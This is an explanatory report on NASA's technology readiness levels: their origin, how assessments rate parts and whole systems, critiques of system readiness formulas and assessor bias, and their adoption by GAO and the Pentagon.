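# Technology readiness levels as a measure of distance to an ambitious goal

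## The nine levels and their origin at NASA

Technology readiness levels (TRLs) are a nine-step scale for how far engineers have demonstrated a technology, from a published principle (level 1) to a system that has worked in actual use (level 9). NASA developed the scale between the 1970s and the 1990s, and defence ministries, research funders and companies have since adopted it. The scale helps project managers judge whether a new engine, sensor or power source has been tested well enough for a mission to depend on it. They have to judge this before they commit to the technology, because engineers can rarely repair a spacecraft after launch.

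The middle column below gives the definitions from *Technology Readiness Levels*, a 1995 white paper that John Mankins wrote in NASA's Advanced Concepts Office. The right-hand column puts them more plainly.

| Level | Definition of 1995 | In plainer words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic principles observed and reported | Scientists have published a finding that might have a use |
| 2 | Technology concept and/or application formulated | Someone has proposed a use, so far without proof |
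| 3 | Analytical and experimental critical function and/or characteristic proof-of-concept | Calculation and laboratory work agree that the central idea holds |
| 4 | Component and/or breadboard validation in laboratory environment | The basic parts work together on a bench |
| 5 | Component and/or breadboard validation in relevant environment | The parts, with realistic equipment around them, work under the stresses that matter most |
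| 6 | System/subsystem model or prototype demonstration in a relevant environment (ground or space) | A representative model of the system works under those stresses |
| 7 | System prototype demonstration in a space environment | A prototype at or near full scale works in space |
| 8 | Actual system completed and "flight qualified" through test and demonstration (ground or space) | The real article has passed its qualification tests |
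| 9 | Actual system "flight proven" through successful mission operations | The real article has done its job on a mission |

At higher levels, engineers test something closer to the final product, in conditions closer to actual use. A *breadboard* is a rough assembly of parts that shows they work together but doesn't have the form of the final product. *Technology Assessment/Insertion*, an appendix to NASA's systems engineering handbook, traces the word to electrical engineers, who filled a board with components to check that a circuit worked as designed. *NPR 7123.1D*, NASA's systems engineering requirements, distinguishes the breadboard from a *brassboard*, which uses as much of the final product as possible and can run in simulated operating conditions. A prototype is closer still to the final product, and *Technology Readiness Assessments using NASA's Best Practices Guide* (Beauchamp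 and Frerking, 2023) describes it as a representative design that engineers test against its performance requirements.

The *operational environment* consists of the conditions in which the finished system will work, such as those in space or on a planet's surface for a spacecraft. A *relevant environment* reproduces only the stresses of actual use that matter most to the technology, usually in a test facility on the ground. A laboratory environment reproduces none of them. The stresses that matter most depend on the device. Mankins gives the example of a radiator that sheds heat through liquid droplets. Whether it works depends on weightlessness, vacuum and temperature together, so engineers can validate it only in space and have to fly a model to reach level 6.

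### A solar array at every level

Suppose a team wants to power a science satellite with a new kind of solar array, a thin film of solar cells on a flexible sheet that rolls up for launch.

The array is at level 1 when a laboratory publishes measurements showing that the film converts light unusually well, even if nobody has a satellite in mind. An engineer takes it to level 2 by proposing the roll-up sheet and sketching what a satellite would gain from it, though the idea is still conjecture. It reaches level 3 when the team calculates how much power the film should yield, makes a few small cells and measures their output. Mankins asked for both the analysis and the experiment, so a promising calculation alone leaves the array at level 2.

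At level 4, the team builds a breadboard. They wire several dozen cells to a shop-bought power converter, lay everything flat on a table and switch on a lamp. The test shows little more than that the pieces work together. For any technology that has to last, Beauchamp and Frerking also require the team at this stage to identify the parts likely to wear out first.

At level 5, in an example close to one of Mankins's own, the team builds a section of real array, with its backing structure and power supplies, and runs it under simulated sunlight in a chamber that reproduces the vacuum and temperatures of orbit. The team also tests how the film degrades. At level 6, it must put a model of the whole array in the chamber, and the model must unroll and deliver power. The model can be smaller than the real array if the engineers understand how the results carry over to full size. If they cannot reproduce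 on the ground how a large sheet unrolls without gravity, they must test the model in space.

The array reaches level 7 when a prototype at or near full size unrolls in orbit, perhaps on a test satellite. It reaches level 8 when the team has built the array that will fly, completed the life tests and qualified it, which means showing in ground tests that it can survive the flight with some margin. It reaches level 9 once the satellite is in orbit and running on the array's power, and the team has fixed any small faults that appeared after launch.

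According to Mankins, all technologies in working systems pass through levels 8 and 9, but projects often skip level 7 and sometimes level 6, because those demonstrations serve more to give managers confidence than to teach researchers anything. He reserved level 7 mainly for technologies that are both risky and critical to the mission. A redesigned technology does not inherit level 9 from the original. If the team later changes the film, the improved array starts again at a lower level, while the old one stays at level 9.

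### Maturity and distance

NASA's handbook appendix describes a level as essentially a performance history, which assessors establish by asking what engineers demonstrated and under what conditions. In the rest of this report, *maturity* means what engineers have demonstrated so far, and *distance* means what remains before the goal, stated as time, cost or probability of success. People easily confuse the two, since a technology at level 6 sounds two-thirds of the way to level 9.

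Beauchamp and Frerking, who work at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, date every level for terrain relative navigation, and the dates show that some levels take much longer to reach than others. The technology lets a spacecraft find its position during landing by matching what its camera sees to a map made from orbit. Engineers explored the concept for Mars in 1989 (level 1) but did not formulate it properly until 2004 (level 2). A proof of concept followed within a year (level 3). In 2007 they ran the software on data from a sounding rocket flight (level 4), and by 2013 they had a working system on prototype hardware in the laboratory (level 5). In 2015 they tested it on a helicopter (level 6) and then on a rocket that used it to steer itself to a landing (level 7). The flight version was complete in 2020 (level 8), and in 2021 it guided NASA's rover down to Mars (level 9).

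One step took fifteen years, another took months, and the whole progression took 32 years. The chevron nozzle, a saw-toothed rim that makes jet engines quieter, went through the full progression in about seven years, according to a NASA project manager quoted in NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels Demystified*.

The same record also shows that the definitions are somewhat flexible. The 2015 rocket flew on Earth, but Mankins's definition of level 7 requires a demonstration in space. By his definitions, the system would have gone straight from level 6 to level 8 when engineers finished testing the flight version in 2020.

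### From a review to a scale

The idea of technology readiness began with a proposal at NASA in 1969, when the agency was planning a space station to follow the Apollo Moon landings. Someone suggested a *technology readiness review* to establish whether engineers could yet develop such a station. NASA already held a flight readiness review before each launch, at which the people responsible checked that the vehicle was fit to fly. Héder (2017), in *From NASA to EU*, takes the episode from a later article by Mankins and regards the flight review as the evident model for the proposal. NASA never built that station, but the idea of a readiness review survived.

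In Lab to Market Leadership's podcast interview *From NASA to Startups*, Mankins said the phrase came into use at NASA's research centres, where staff were working on whatever would follow Apollo. Everyone around them was preparing launches, so they described their work in terms that launch people would understand.

The budget then collapsed, and in the mid-1970s, Mankins recalled, NASA and the aerospace industry held workshops to win back support for space technology. The resulting documents graded technologies on a ten-step "state of the art" scale. Stan Sadin, of the space technology office at NASA headquarters, led several of the workshops. He took "technology readiness" from the reviews and "level" from the ten-step scale. He decided that ten levels were too many, so he used six and later seven. Until then each specialty had described progress by its own kinds of test, but Sadin's phrases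 were short and general enough to cover rockets, electronics and life support. He used them in long planning documents meant to show decision-makers what more money would buy.

NASA's article dates Sadin's first scale to 1974 and gives it seven levels from the start. Mankins, who was a student at the time, dates the ten-step scale that preceded it to around 1975. The two accounts are not quite consistent, and *Technology Readiness Assessments* (Mankins, 2007) gives the date only as the mid-1970s.

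Besides money, NASA was motivated by failed handovers of technology from researchers to missions. Apollo and the robotic Explorer, Pioneer and Mariner missions had left it with a large stock of new technology that the managers of later missions wanted to adapt, while other projects were trying out new concepts. Too often, Héder writes, the handover failed and the new concept never flew. The two sides disagreed about what counted as proof. A researcher could reasonably think a device proven once it worked on the bench, while a mission planner, with a whole spacecraft at stake, would want to see it survive something like a flight. Olechowski, Eppinger and Joglekar (2015), in *Technology Readiness Levels at 40*, quote Sadin, who attributed the levels to "the differing perceptions of the researchers and the mission planners". When NASA's managers compared successful and failed handovers, they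 found that in the successful ones the research project had kept testing until its technology was close to flight readiness. Héder gives no count of the cases, so this is better read as the managers' experience than as a measurement.

Apollo played a limited part in the scale's origin. It gave NASA the habit of the flight readiness review and, with the robotic missions, a stock of technology worth reusing. NASA never used the scale to manage Apollo, because the last crew returned from the Moon in December 1972, before Sadin devised it. Any level now assigned to Apollo's technology is assigned in hindsight.

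### Publication, and two more levels

About fourteen years passed between the scale's conception and its publication. Sadin, Povinelli and Rosen presented it in *The NASA technology push towards future space mission systems* at an astronautics congress in Bangalore in October 1988, and *Acta Astronautica* printed the paper in 1989. This gap probably explains why NASA's handbook dates the levels to the 1980s.

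In the paper, written after the loss of the shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, Sadin and his colleagues proposed that NASA develop some technologies before any mission needed them. The agency had mostly developed technology when a large programme such as Apollo or the Space Shuttle required it. A technology without a mission could not be tested in flight, so NASA needed another way to record its progress. Until then it had sorted such work into four loose categories: basic research, feasibility, development and demonstration. Seven levels replaced these categories, and the later nine-level version changed the wording of several levels.

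| Level | Wording of 1989 | What the nine-level version changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic principles observed and reported | Nothing |
| 2 | Potential application validated | Looser: it is enough to formulate the application |
| 3 | Proof of concept demonstrated analytically and/or experimentally | Stricter: analysis and experiment are both necessary |
| 4 | Component and/or breadboard laboratory validated | Nothing of substance |
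| 5 | Component and/or breadboard validated in simulated or real-space environment | "Relevant environment" replaces the phrase about space |
| 6 | System adequacy validated in simulated environment | A model or prototype is enough, and the test may be on the ground or in space |
| 7 | System adequacy validated in space | The test concerns a prototype, which leaves room above it for the finished system |

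The 1989 scheme also set the level a part had to reach before testing could stop and it could fly, which depended on the kind of part. Mission managers could accept electronic circuits at level 5, after ground tests in a simulated environment, but a propulsion system needed at least level 6 and preferably level 7. Héder thinks the loss of this rule in later uses outside space is serious. Without it, managers can tell from a level what engineers have shown, but not whether that is enough. The paper also dealt with the handover problem. General research was to cover levels 1 to 4 and work for particular missions levels 3 to 7, so both groups would work on the technology at levels 3 and 4.

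Levels 8 and 9 came out of a dispute between NASA's technologists and its flight planners. Mankins moved to NASA headquarters around 1986 or 1987 and took charge of technology for a proposed return to the Moon and a journey to Mars. When he used Sadin's levels with the flight planners at NASA's centres in Alabama and Houston, they began to talk of a separate set of flight readiness levels, which would have left the technologists with only the lower levels. Mankins extended the existing scale up to the operational system so that no second one would be needed. In the interview, he called this a "defensive measure" but conceded that the planners had a point, because people need to know whether something has worked in its operational environment. There was a good deal of resistance, which faded after about 1989, when he also became technology lead for the flight planners and could settle the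 matter for both groups.

The nine levels were official by 1991, when NASA's *Integrated Technology Plan for the Civil Space Program* (1991) printed them in nearly the form that Mankins later published. The plan also split the work of advancing a technology among different parts of the agency. The space research programme would normally take a technology to level 5, then development ahead of a specific project and finally the flight project itself would take it through the remaining levels. Moving technologies from the laboratory to flight projects remained difficult, and according to the plan, outside reviewers had recently named this as one of the programme's main problems.

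Mankins's white paper of 6 April 1995 added the explanation of each level that the scale had lacked. He gave each level a paragraph of discussion, at least one example and a note on cost. Levels 1 and 2 cost a space project very little, because science budgets pay for them. Level 4 probably costs several times as much as level 3, level 5 several times as much as level 4, and level 8 is typically the most expensive. He gave no sums of money and did not say how long it takes to move up the levels. He had no obvious place to publish the paper, so he put it on the internet from his own desk without asking anyone. As he remembers it, nobody at NASA was thinking then about whether he was allowed to.

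## How a technology, and then a whole system, is given a level

Engineers assign levels in a *readiness assessment*, a review in which assessors examine the evidence for each new part of a system. In 2020, NASA published its *Technology Readiness Assessment Best Practices Guide* (Kimmel, Beauchamp and colleagues, 2020), and the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, published its *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide*. NASA's guide followed a complaint from GAO auditors that the agency chose and rated critical technologies too subjectively. According to Beauchamp and Frerking, the head of NASA then asked for a guide that would apply across the agency.

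The NASA and GAO procedures complement each other. NASA's assessors establish what the mission requires, identify the new technologies, decide how much of the system each test must include, rate each technology and then work out a level for the whole system. In GAO's procedure, someone also plans the review and chooses the team before the rating, and afterwards the team writes a report that managers are supposed to use.

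### From the mission to the rating

Suppose the makers of the roll-up solar array believe it has reached level 6 and offer it to a satellite project. The assessors begin with the mission. The makers and the project have to agree how much power the array must deliver, in which orbit and for how many years, because a level is based on success in meeting those requirements. Early in a technology's life, nobody knows the requirements in that much detail. Beauchamp and Frerking therefore ask only for a general class of mission at the low levels, a typical reference mission at the middle levels, and the requirements of one specific mission from level 6 upwards. Vague requirements were one reason NASA's ratings used to be inconsistent. A technology might have qualified for Earth orbit but not for the surface of Mars, and its level alone would not show the difference.

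Next, the assessors list the critical technologies. GAO counts a part as critical if the system needs it to perform as required within budget and schedule, and if the part is new or used in a new way. NASA sorts parts into three groups by whether their function, form and environment go beyond what engineers have demonstrated. A part that has flown in the same form and conditions is *heritage*, and a new design that stays within the range of proven ones is *standard engineering*. Everything else is *new technology*, and often only this group gets a level. On the satellite, the film and the unrolling mechanism would be new technology, while the bracket that holds them would be standard engineering if engineers have tested its metal over the temperatures it will meet.

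A part that the assessors leave off the list gets no level, however risky it is. Olechowski and colleagues interviewed engineers and managers at seven organisations and found two policies on which parts to rate. Oil and gas companies rate everything, and a consultant described spreadsheets containing "every nut and bolt of every equipment". The defence company Raytheon rates only the critical technologies, which takes less work but may leave a risky part unreviewed. Its teams must also revisit the list whenever a design change adds subsystems.

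The assessors then define the relevant environment. For the array, this would include vacuum, strong sunlight, temperature swings and launch vibration. They may leave out a stress that cannot affect the part. NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center gives the example of hardware too heavy and stiff for launch vibration to affect. This is sensible, but a team that interprets the rule generously can reach a level with easier tests. In *The TRA Tool* (2025), Popovich, who designs spacecraft systems at Northrop Grumman, counts such tailoring among the ways to claim progress. He also mentions teams that count an earlier version of a product as the breadboard or prototype of the new one.

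Once the assessors have settled the environment, they compare the test results with NASA's *exit criteria*, the evidence that a technology needs for each level. The National Research Council's *Definitions of Technology Readiness Levels* (2008) reprints them. Level 1 requires a peer-reviewed publication, level 2 a written account of the application's feasibility and benefit, and level 3 results that confirm predictions of the key parameters. For levels 4 to 7, the main criterion is documented test performance that agrees with analytical predictions. Level 8 requires tests of the final product that verify the predictions, and level 9 requires documented results from a mission.

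A successful test is therefore not enough. NASA expects the team to predict the result before the test and to explain any difference that exceeds the uncertainty of the analysis. If the solar array produced a fifth more power in the chamber than its makers had calculated, and they could not explain the surplus, they would have little basis for predicting how the film behaves in conditions that the chamber cannot reproduce.

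NASA's guide breaks level 6 down into fifteen questions. They cover what the makers and the customer agreed, what the analysis predicted, how the tests turned out and whether the documents are complete. To move an array from level 5 to level 6, the makers must answer all fifteen successfully, with objective evidence such as a test report.

If a project uses independent reviewers, they then assign the level. At Goddard, the reviewers are the centre's chief engineer and the chief engineer and chief technologist of its engineering directorate, who call in specialists when needed. The technology's makers give the reviewers a diagram showing where the part sits in the system, the history of any earlier version, a list of changes and the makers' own rating. The reviewers record their finding and reasons. NASA also lets projects assess themselves, and GAO encourages managers to do so regularly to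 follow their progress.

NASA recommends assessing a mission's technologies three times during planning. The last assessment checks whether each new technology has reached level 6 before the *preliminary design review*, where a project presents its outline design and asks to continue. NASA considers a new technology at level 6 roughly as risky as an ordinary new design. Popovich observes that parts at level 6 or above generally avoid scrutiny, so a project has much to gain from a generous rating in this last assessment.

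### The same hardware at different levels

Because a level depends on the mission, one piece of hardware can have several levels at once. In NASA's example, a technology that has worked in low Earth orbit is at level 9 for another Earth-observing mission. The same technology may be at level 4 for a Venus lander, because nobody has shown that it can survive on Venus.

A change in the design can also lower the level, though NASA's rules differ on how far. At Goddard, a component built to the same drawings and flown in the same environment keeps level 9. It drops to level 7 if its configuration changes in a way that should not affect the technology. Under the flowchart in NASA's 2007 systems engineering handbook, which Olechowski and colleagues reproduce in part, an identical unit in a different configuration falls to level 5, at least at first. A project could therefore present much the same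 component as ready for a mission or as short of level 6, depending on which rule it followed.

A technology can become obsolete even if its design and purpose stay the same. Héder gives the example of SHA-1, a cryptographic function from the 1990s that turns a message of any length into a short code, or fingerprint. The fingerprint is reliable only while nobody can find two messages with the same one. When SHA-1 was new, Héder writes, finding such a pair was practically impossible even for a wealthy state. By 2015 it cost about $100,000 at Amazon's prices for renting computers, and SHA-1 was obsolete. Héder attributes the change to cheaper computing, though cryptographers had also found shortcuts that made the search much easier. SHA-1 had been at level 9, and the scale has no level for a technology that once worked but no longer does.

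Héder concludes that a level for information technology means little unless the environment and date are stated with it. He thinks the scale suits space hardware better because space hardly changes. A solar array that survived orbit in 1995 would face much the same vacuum and sunlight today, whereas attackers keep getting better at breaking cryptographic functions.

Even with the use and the date fixed, someone has to decide which level is high enough. The 1989 paper set a lower level for electronics than for propulsion, but NASA now generally asks for level 6 for all parts before the preliminary design review. A single level is simpler for managers to apply, though it leaves out what engineers know about which kinds of hardware tend to fail after passing ground tests.

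### From parts to a system

Managers usually want to know the level of the whole satellite, not just its solar array. NASA applies a *weakest-link rule*, under which a system's level can be no higher than that of its least mature part. If the array is at level 5 and every other new technology is at level 7, the satellite is at level 5.

A system can even have a lower level than any of its parts. This can happen when engineers combine components that have each flown before into a new arrangement meant to do something none of them did alone. They must assemble the system and test whether it does this before it can reach level 6, but they need not repeat the environmental tests if each component will work in the same conditions as before.

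The connections between parts cause similar trouble. In NASA's example, a data link that carries 10 kilobits a second from a new instrument can use ordinary protocols and is standard engineering, but at 10 terabits a second the link itself becomes a new technology. Beauchamp and Frerking therefore limit a component tested in isolation to level 5. A system reaches level 6 if engineers test it as a whole. It can also reach level 6 without that test if every new component has reached level 5 against the system's requirements, and analysis shows that the connections are standard and that no new behaviour will appear when the components work together. This second route depends heavily on the analysis, which may miss unexpected behaviour.

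The weakest-link rule directs attention to parts that have fallen behind. A director at Raytheon told Olechowski and colleagues that it "quickly draws a red line around the low TRLs" and makes the programme manager put resources into them. But a low level may be easy to raise. An engineering manager at BP described a *blowout preventer*, the assembly of valves that seals an oil well in an emergency. It needed new outlet valves, which were at level 3 because nobody had tested them under the sea. The rule therefore put the whole blowout preventer at level 3, which alarmed senior managers. Yet engineers could quickly and easily bring the valves to level 5 by putting them in a pressure chamber.

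The rule had correctly identified the least-tested part, but the managers mistook that part's level for a measure of how much trouble lay ahead. On another BP project, with more than 500 rated components, staff gave management a chart that also marked each component's development difficulty as low, medium or high. The rule also discards a lot of information, since a system with one part at level 3 and 499 at level 9 gets the same rating as one with all 500 at level 3.

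### A formula for system readiness

In 2006, the American systems engineer Brian Sauser and his colleagues proposed an alternative that adds a second scale, the *integration readiness level* (IRL), to rate the connection between two parts. In the current version that Popovich reproduces, it runs from 0, where there is no connection, to 9, where the connection has worked on a mission. At level 1 engineers have identified the interface, at level 3 they have established that the parts are compatible, and at level 4 they have validated the connection in a laboratory. The higher levels follow the TRL scale through relevant and operational environments.

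Sauser and his colleagues then combined the two scales into a *system readiness level* (SRL) between 0 and 1. In its usual form, the calculation starts by dividing every TRL and IRL by 9. Each part then gets its own score:

SRLᵢ = (IRLᵢ₁ × TRL₁ + IRLᵢ₂ × TRL₂ + … + IRLᵢₙ × TRLₙ) ÷ mᵢ

Here *n* is the number of parts, and IRLᵢⱼ is the level of the connection between part *i* and part *j*. A part's connection to itself counts as 1. The divisor mᵢ is the number of parts that part *i* connects to, including itself. The whole system's score is the average of its parts' scores.

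For example, a solar array might be at level 6 and a flight-proven power unit at level 9. If engineers have established that the two are compatible but have not yet tested them together, the connection is at level 3. Dividing the three levels by 9 gives 0.67, 1 and 0.33.

| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Solar array | (1 × 0.67 + 0.33 × 1) ÷ 2 | 0.50 |
| Power unit | (0.33 × 0.67 + 1 × 1) ÷ 2 | 0.61 |
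| Whole system | (0.50 + 0.61) ÷ 2 | 0.56 |

The power unit has worked in space, but it scores only 0.61 because its connection to the array is immature. If engineers proved the connection on a mission and changed nothing else, the system's score would rise to 0.83. Under the ordinary weakest-link rule for parts, the system would be at level 6 before and after.

Readiness levels form an *ordinal scale*. They put stages in order, like places in a race, but the steps between them have no fixed size, so level 6 is not twice as advanced as level 3. Multiplying levels is not valid, because the result depends on how the scale's designers happened to number the stages.

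Suppose a rival design has an array and a power unit that are both at level 7, and engineers have validated their connection in a laboratory, which is integration level 4. It scores 0.562, just ahead of the first design at 0.556. Now suppose Sauser had numbered the fourth integration step 3.5 instead of 4. The step would still come between 3 and 5 and require the same laboratory test. Yet the rival's score would fall to 0.540, putting the first design ahead even though nobody had learned anything about either design. The weakest-link rule is crude, but it doesn't have this flaw, since the lowest level on a single scale stays the lowest however one numbers the steps.

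Jimenez and Mavris, two other engineers, published similar objections in 2014, which Olechowski and colleagues summarise. They objected to the averaging and doubted that one integration scale could fit every kind of system. They also pointed out that the formula requires technology and integration to be independent, but they considered integration part of technology readiness. A prototype at level 6 has usually already worked with the parts around it, so the calculation may count the same evidence twice. Jimenez and Mavris proposed writing the integration requirements into the description of each TRL instead.

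Defenders of system readiness levels are right that the TRLs of individual parts leave out the connections between them. A technology manager with eighteen years in the oil industry told Olechowski and colleagues that many of the big mistakes he had seen came from poor management of interfaces. Popovich argues that neither the lowest TRL nor the average TRL captures these connections, and that calculating a score makes the assessment of a system more deterministic. Managers can also project the score forward by entering the dates when they expect each part and connection to advance. In Popovich's sample projections, the score rises sharply once engineers begin to assemble and test the system. By then the parts may have been at level 6 for some time, so a manager who followed only their levels would have seen little change.

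This defence holds up best for a manager who follows a single system over time. If one level rises and none falls, the score rises however the steps are numbered, so the manager can trust the direction of change. The size of the rise does depend on the numbering, and so can a comparison between two systems. The score also looks more precise than it is, because it cannot be more reliable than the ratings people put into it.

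Few of the organisations that Olechowski and colleagues visited found the formula useful. A systems engineering team at the farm machinery company John Deere tried it on one project and gave it up. "We started working on the math and it didn't work," one of them said. A technologist at NASA said everybody wanted a measure for whole systems but nobody had come up with a useful one. Olechowski and colleagues doubt that one number can usefully describe a complex system, and would rather give managers a better picture of all the separate ratings.

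Popovich has since built a software tool that calculates the scores from an engineering model of a spacecraft. He questions whether one number can describe a connection that may be mechanical, electrical and thermal at once, and he finds that the written definitions of the system levels don't always match the calculated values. He still plans to run the calculation on past space programmes to see how scores normally rise. Without that comparison, a manager who sees a score of 0.56 cannot tell whether the project is ahead or behind.

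### Fifteen problems at seven organisations

Olechowski and colleagues conducted the interviews behind these examples at NASA, Raytheon, BP, the aircraft maker Bombardier, John Deere, the power equipment company Alstom and Google, where they spoke to people who develop consumer electronics. They chose the organisations for variety. NASA and Raytheon had used TRLs for more than eight years, while Alstom and Google had used them for less than two. The interviews were *semi-structured*, meaning the researchers prepared topics but let people talk around them. They also read the organisations' internal guidelines where they could get them, marked every difficulty anyone mentioned and sorted these difficulties into fifteen problems.

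| Group | Problem | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| System complexity | Integration | A change to one part forces changes in others, which separate ratings miss |
| | Interfaces | Assessors rate the parts but not the connections |
| | Scope | Rating every part takes too much work, and rating only some may miss a risk |
| | New parts or environments | People disagree about how far a proven system drops after a small change |
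| | Priorities | Managers cannot tell from the ratings which part to work on first |
| | System readiness | Managers want one figure for the whole system and have no good one |
| | Visualisation | Hundreds of ratings end up in a spreadsheet |
| Planning and review | Project stages | New technology and new products develop at different speeds |
| | Waivers | Few organisations have a procedure for proceeding with a part below the required level |
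| | Back-up plans | No rule connects a low level to the need for an alternative |
| | Effort to progress | A level doesn't show how much work the next one will take |
| | Confidence to progress | Managers judge by instinct whether a technology will advance |
| | Product planning | Managers struggle to tell which technologies later products can use |
| Validity | Subjectivity | Assessors disagree, and some have an interest in the result |
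| | Imprecision | People read words such as "demonstration" and "validation" differently |

Most of these problems concern how managers use the levels. BP, for example, allowed a project to continue with a technology below the required level only after fifteen people had signed a report. The US Department of Defense's guidance also covers such waivers, but the researchers found no formal procedure anywhere else, even though projects often missed the required level. An engineer at Bombardier said that his colleagues made lists of TRLs and then used them "listlessly".

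The researchers also compared the number of problems at each organisation with its years of experience using TRLs. Google, which was new to them, and NASA, which had used them longest, reported few problems. John Deere and Bombardier, whose experience fell in between, reported the most. Olechowski and colleagues see this as a learning curve, in which organisations discover difficulties as they gain experience and later solve some of them. Seven organisations are too few to establish one, and people may also report fewer problems because they have grown used to them.

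The sample was also uneven. The study lists nineteen interviewees by role, seven under BP and only one under Raytheon. It is good evidence that these problems occur in very different industries, but it cannot show how common each one is or how much it costs.

### Disagreement and bias among assessors

The last two problems in the table affect all the others, because every later calculation starts from the ratings. An engineering manager at John Deere said that when a choice between technologies depends on TRLs, people always rate the one they prefer higher than their colleagues do. A BP executive doubted that three people on the same project would give all the equipment the same levels. At Bombardier, reviewers had read the same definition, but one would ask for a particular test while another thought a simulation would do. Alstom's divisions used at least three versions of the scale.

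These are the impressions of experienced people, and they agree with one another, but they are not measurements. To measure how much assessors disagree, researchers would have to have several of them rate the same evidence separately. Olechowski and colleagues did not do this, but they recommended that others study whether assessments are repeatable.

NASA had come to a similar view from its own experience. Beauchamp and Frerking, writing after surveys of all the agency's centres in 2012 and 2013, report that technologists overestimated readiness while flight projects were too cautious. Ratings also varied between centres, and between the boards that reviewed proposals for different missions. NASA had created the scale four decades earlier to bring researchers and mission planners together, but the two groups still interpreted their common vocabulary differently. GAO describes much the same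 split across the government, where scientists, programme managers and systems engineers each judge readiness from their own point of view.

The direction of the bias depends on what the rater stands to gain. Popovich notes that companies may inflate levels in their sales material, while people who apply for funding may understate them. Sellers want the technology to look finished, but applicants need there to be work left to do. Independent reviewers have less to gain either way, but they usually know less about the technology. Olechowski and colleagues point out that for a very complex technology, the person who leads its development may be the only one who knows enough to rate it.

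NASA's remedy is to make assessors answer detailed questions and document the evidence. This reduces the influence of an advocate's enthusiasm, but people still have to decide which stresses belong in the relevant environment and whether they understand a surprising test result.

Some researchers have looked for a measure that doesn't rely on assessors. For *Is it Ready?*, Rea and Kamp (2023) searched an online library for technical publications containing a term such as "software defined radio". They calculated what share of each year's publications contained the term and tracked how this share changed over five, seven or ten years. To calibrate the method, they collected 60 cases, mostly from American weapons programmes, in which official sources had indicated whether a technology was mature. It was mature in 31 of them. They report that the change in the share of publications predicted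 maturity for the technologies they analysed.

The method takes few resources and anyone can repeat it, but it replaces less of the assessors' judgement than it seems to. Many of the 60 cases rest on official assessments, so a bias in those assessments would carry over into the calibration. Rea and Kamp also sorted technologies only into mature and immature, which is much easier than choosing among nine levels. They acknowledge that the search terms for some military technologies may not match the words authors use in public.

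## How defence, space and research agencies adopted the scale

NASA devised the scale to help its researchers hand technology over to its own missions. The Pentagon later adopted it to stop weapons programmes from overrunning their budgets, and the European Union adopted it to get more products out of its research. Both kept the nine numbers but changed what a project could do once it reached a given level.

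### The audit of 1999

In the late 1990s, the Pentagon planned to raise its spending on new weapons to about $60 billion a year by 2001, 40 per cent more than in 1997. A Senate subcommittee asked GAO, then called the General Accounting Office, whether the Pentagon could learn from how successful companies bring new technology into their products. For its report, *Better Management of Technology Development Can Improve Weapon System Outcomes* (1999), GAO borrowed TRLs from NASA and the Air Force Research Laboratory.

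GAO's auditors studied 23 technologies. Four were commercial: a solar cell array for a Hughes satellite, and adaptive cruise control, voice-activated controls and night vision for Ford cars. The other nineteen belonged to five weapons programmes, including an attack submarine, an airborne laser and the Comanche helicopter. The auditors asked the managers of each technology what readiness level it had reached when it entered a product's design. The answers ranged from 2 to 9, and the auditors compared some of them with what happened to the product.

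| Product | Levels at the start | Cost growth | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comanche helicopter | Engine and rotor 5; infrared sensor, helmet display and avionics 3 | 101% | 120% |
| BAT anti-tank weapon | Acoustic sensor 2; infrared seeker, warhead, navigation unit and data processors 3 | 88% | 62% |
| Hughes HS-702 satellite | Solar cell array 6 | None | None |
| Ford Jaguar | Cruise control and voice controls 8 | None | None |

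The BAT was a small guided weapon meant to find tanks from far away by their sound. When the Army launched the programme, the acoustic sensor existed only in paper studies, and the Army didn't build a prototype for more than six years. On the Comanche, the Army counted on new avionics and a new infrared sensor to meet its weight, cost and performance requirements. About ten years after the programme began, neither had passed level 5.

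The table makes the scale look more predictive than the study could show. The managers assigned the levels when they already knew which projects had run into trouble. GAO picked the companies for their success and deliberately included some weapons programmes with problems. A combat helicopter is also much harder to build than a car's voice controls. GAO acknowledged that changes in the Comanche's scope, funding and pace had contributed to its overruns.

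A comparison within the Comanche programme is more informative, because differences in management or funding between programmes cannot explain the result. The rotor and engine, which started at level 5, added little to the overruns and had fewer problems than the avionics and infrared sensor, which started at level 3. But the comparison covers only four parts, and the electronics may simply have been harder to develop.

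### Why GAO asked for level 7

GAO's main argument was that a delay costs less before product development begins. A failed test in the laboratory holds up a small team, while the same failure during product development holds up a large engineering force. Industry experts told the auditors that solving a problem before product development costs about a tenth as much as solving it afterwards.

Most of the companies waited until a technology had reached the equivalent of level 8, but they accepted space technology at level 6 because level 7 would have required a flight. The Pentagon launched its programmes much earlier, often while researchers were still developing the technology. The Air Force Research Laboratory considered level 6 an acceptable risk for a programme's first phase, and level 7 for *engineering and manufacturing development*, the later phase that most resembled the start of a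 commercial product. GAO also recommended level 7 for the start of that later phase, before the Pentagon committed to a cost, a schedule and a required performance.

The recommendation allowed exceptions. A programme with plenty of time and money could accept a lower level, and one that depended entirely on a single technology might need a higher one. Héder describes the recommendation as a ban on anything below level 7, which is stricter than what the auditors wrote.

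They also explained why the Pentagon kept accepting immature technology. Its research organisations usually had only enough money to take a technology to level 5, while development for specific weapons received 79 per cent of the research and development budget. A technology often had to join a weapons programme to get any further. New programmes had to promise exceptional performance to win funding. Once a programme was under way, a manager who asked for another year to finish a technology risked losing the money for the next phase.

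GAO recommended that research organisations develop technologies to at least level 6, and that programme managers have the authority to refuse immature ones. The Pentagon generally agreed, but said its managers could already do so. GAO had found that the managers often couldn't, because the weapon's requirements left no alternative.

Waiting for level 7 does not make a technology mature faster. Ford's voice controls and Hughes's solar cells each took more than ten years. The companies kept most of that time out of their product schedules by starting product development later. GAO conceded that some of the gap between commercial and military development times came from measuring them from different starting points. A buyer who waits for level 7 may wait a long time, but can expect fewer surprises after committing to the product.

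### From advice to law in the United States

The Pentagon formally endorsed TRLs in 2001. It published a handbook for assessors, the *deskbook*, in 2003 and revised its guidance in 2005, 2009 and 2011, according to the Department of Defense's current *Technology Readiness Assessment Guidebook* (2023). Australia's defence department also adopted the scale after a review in 2003.

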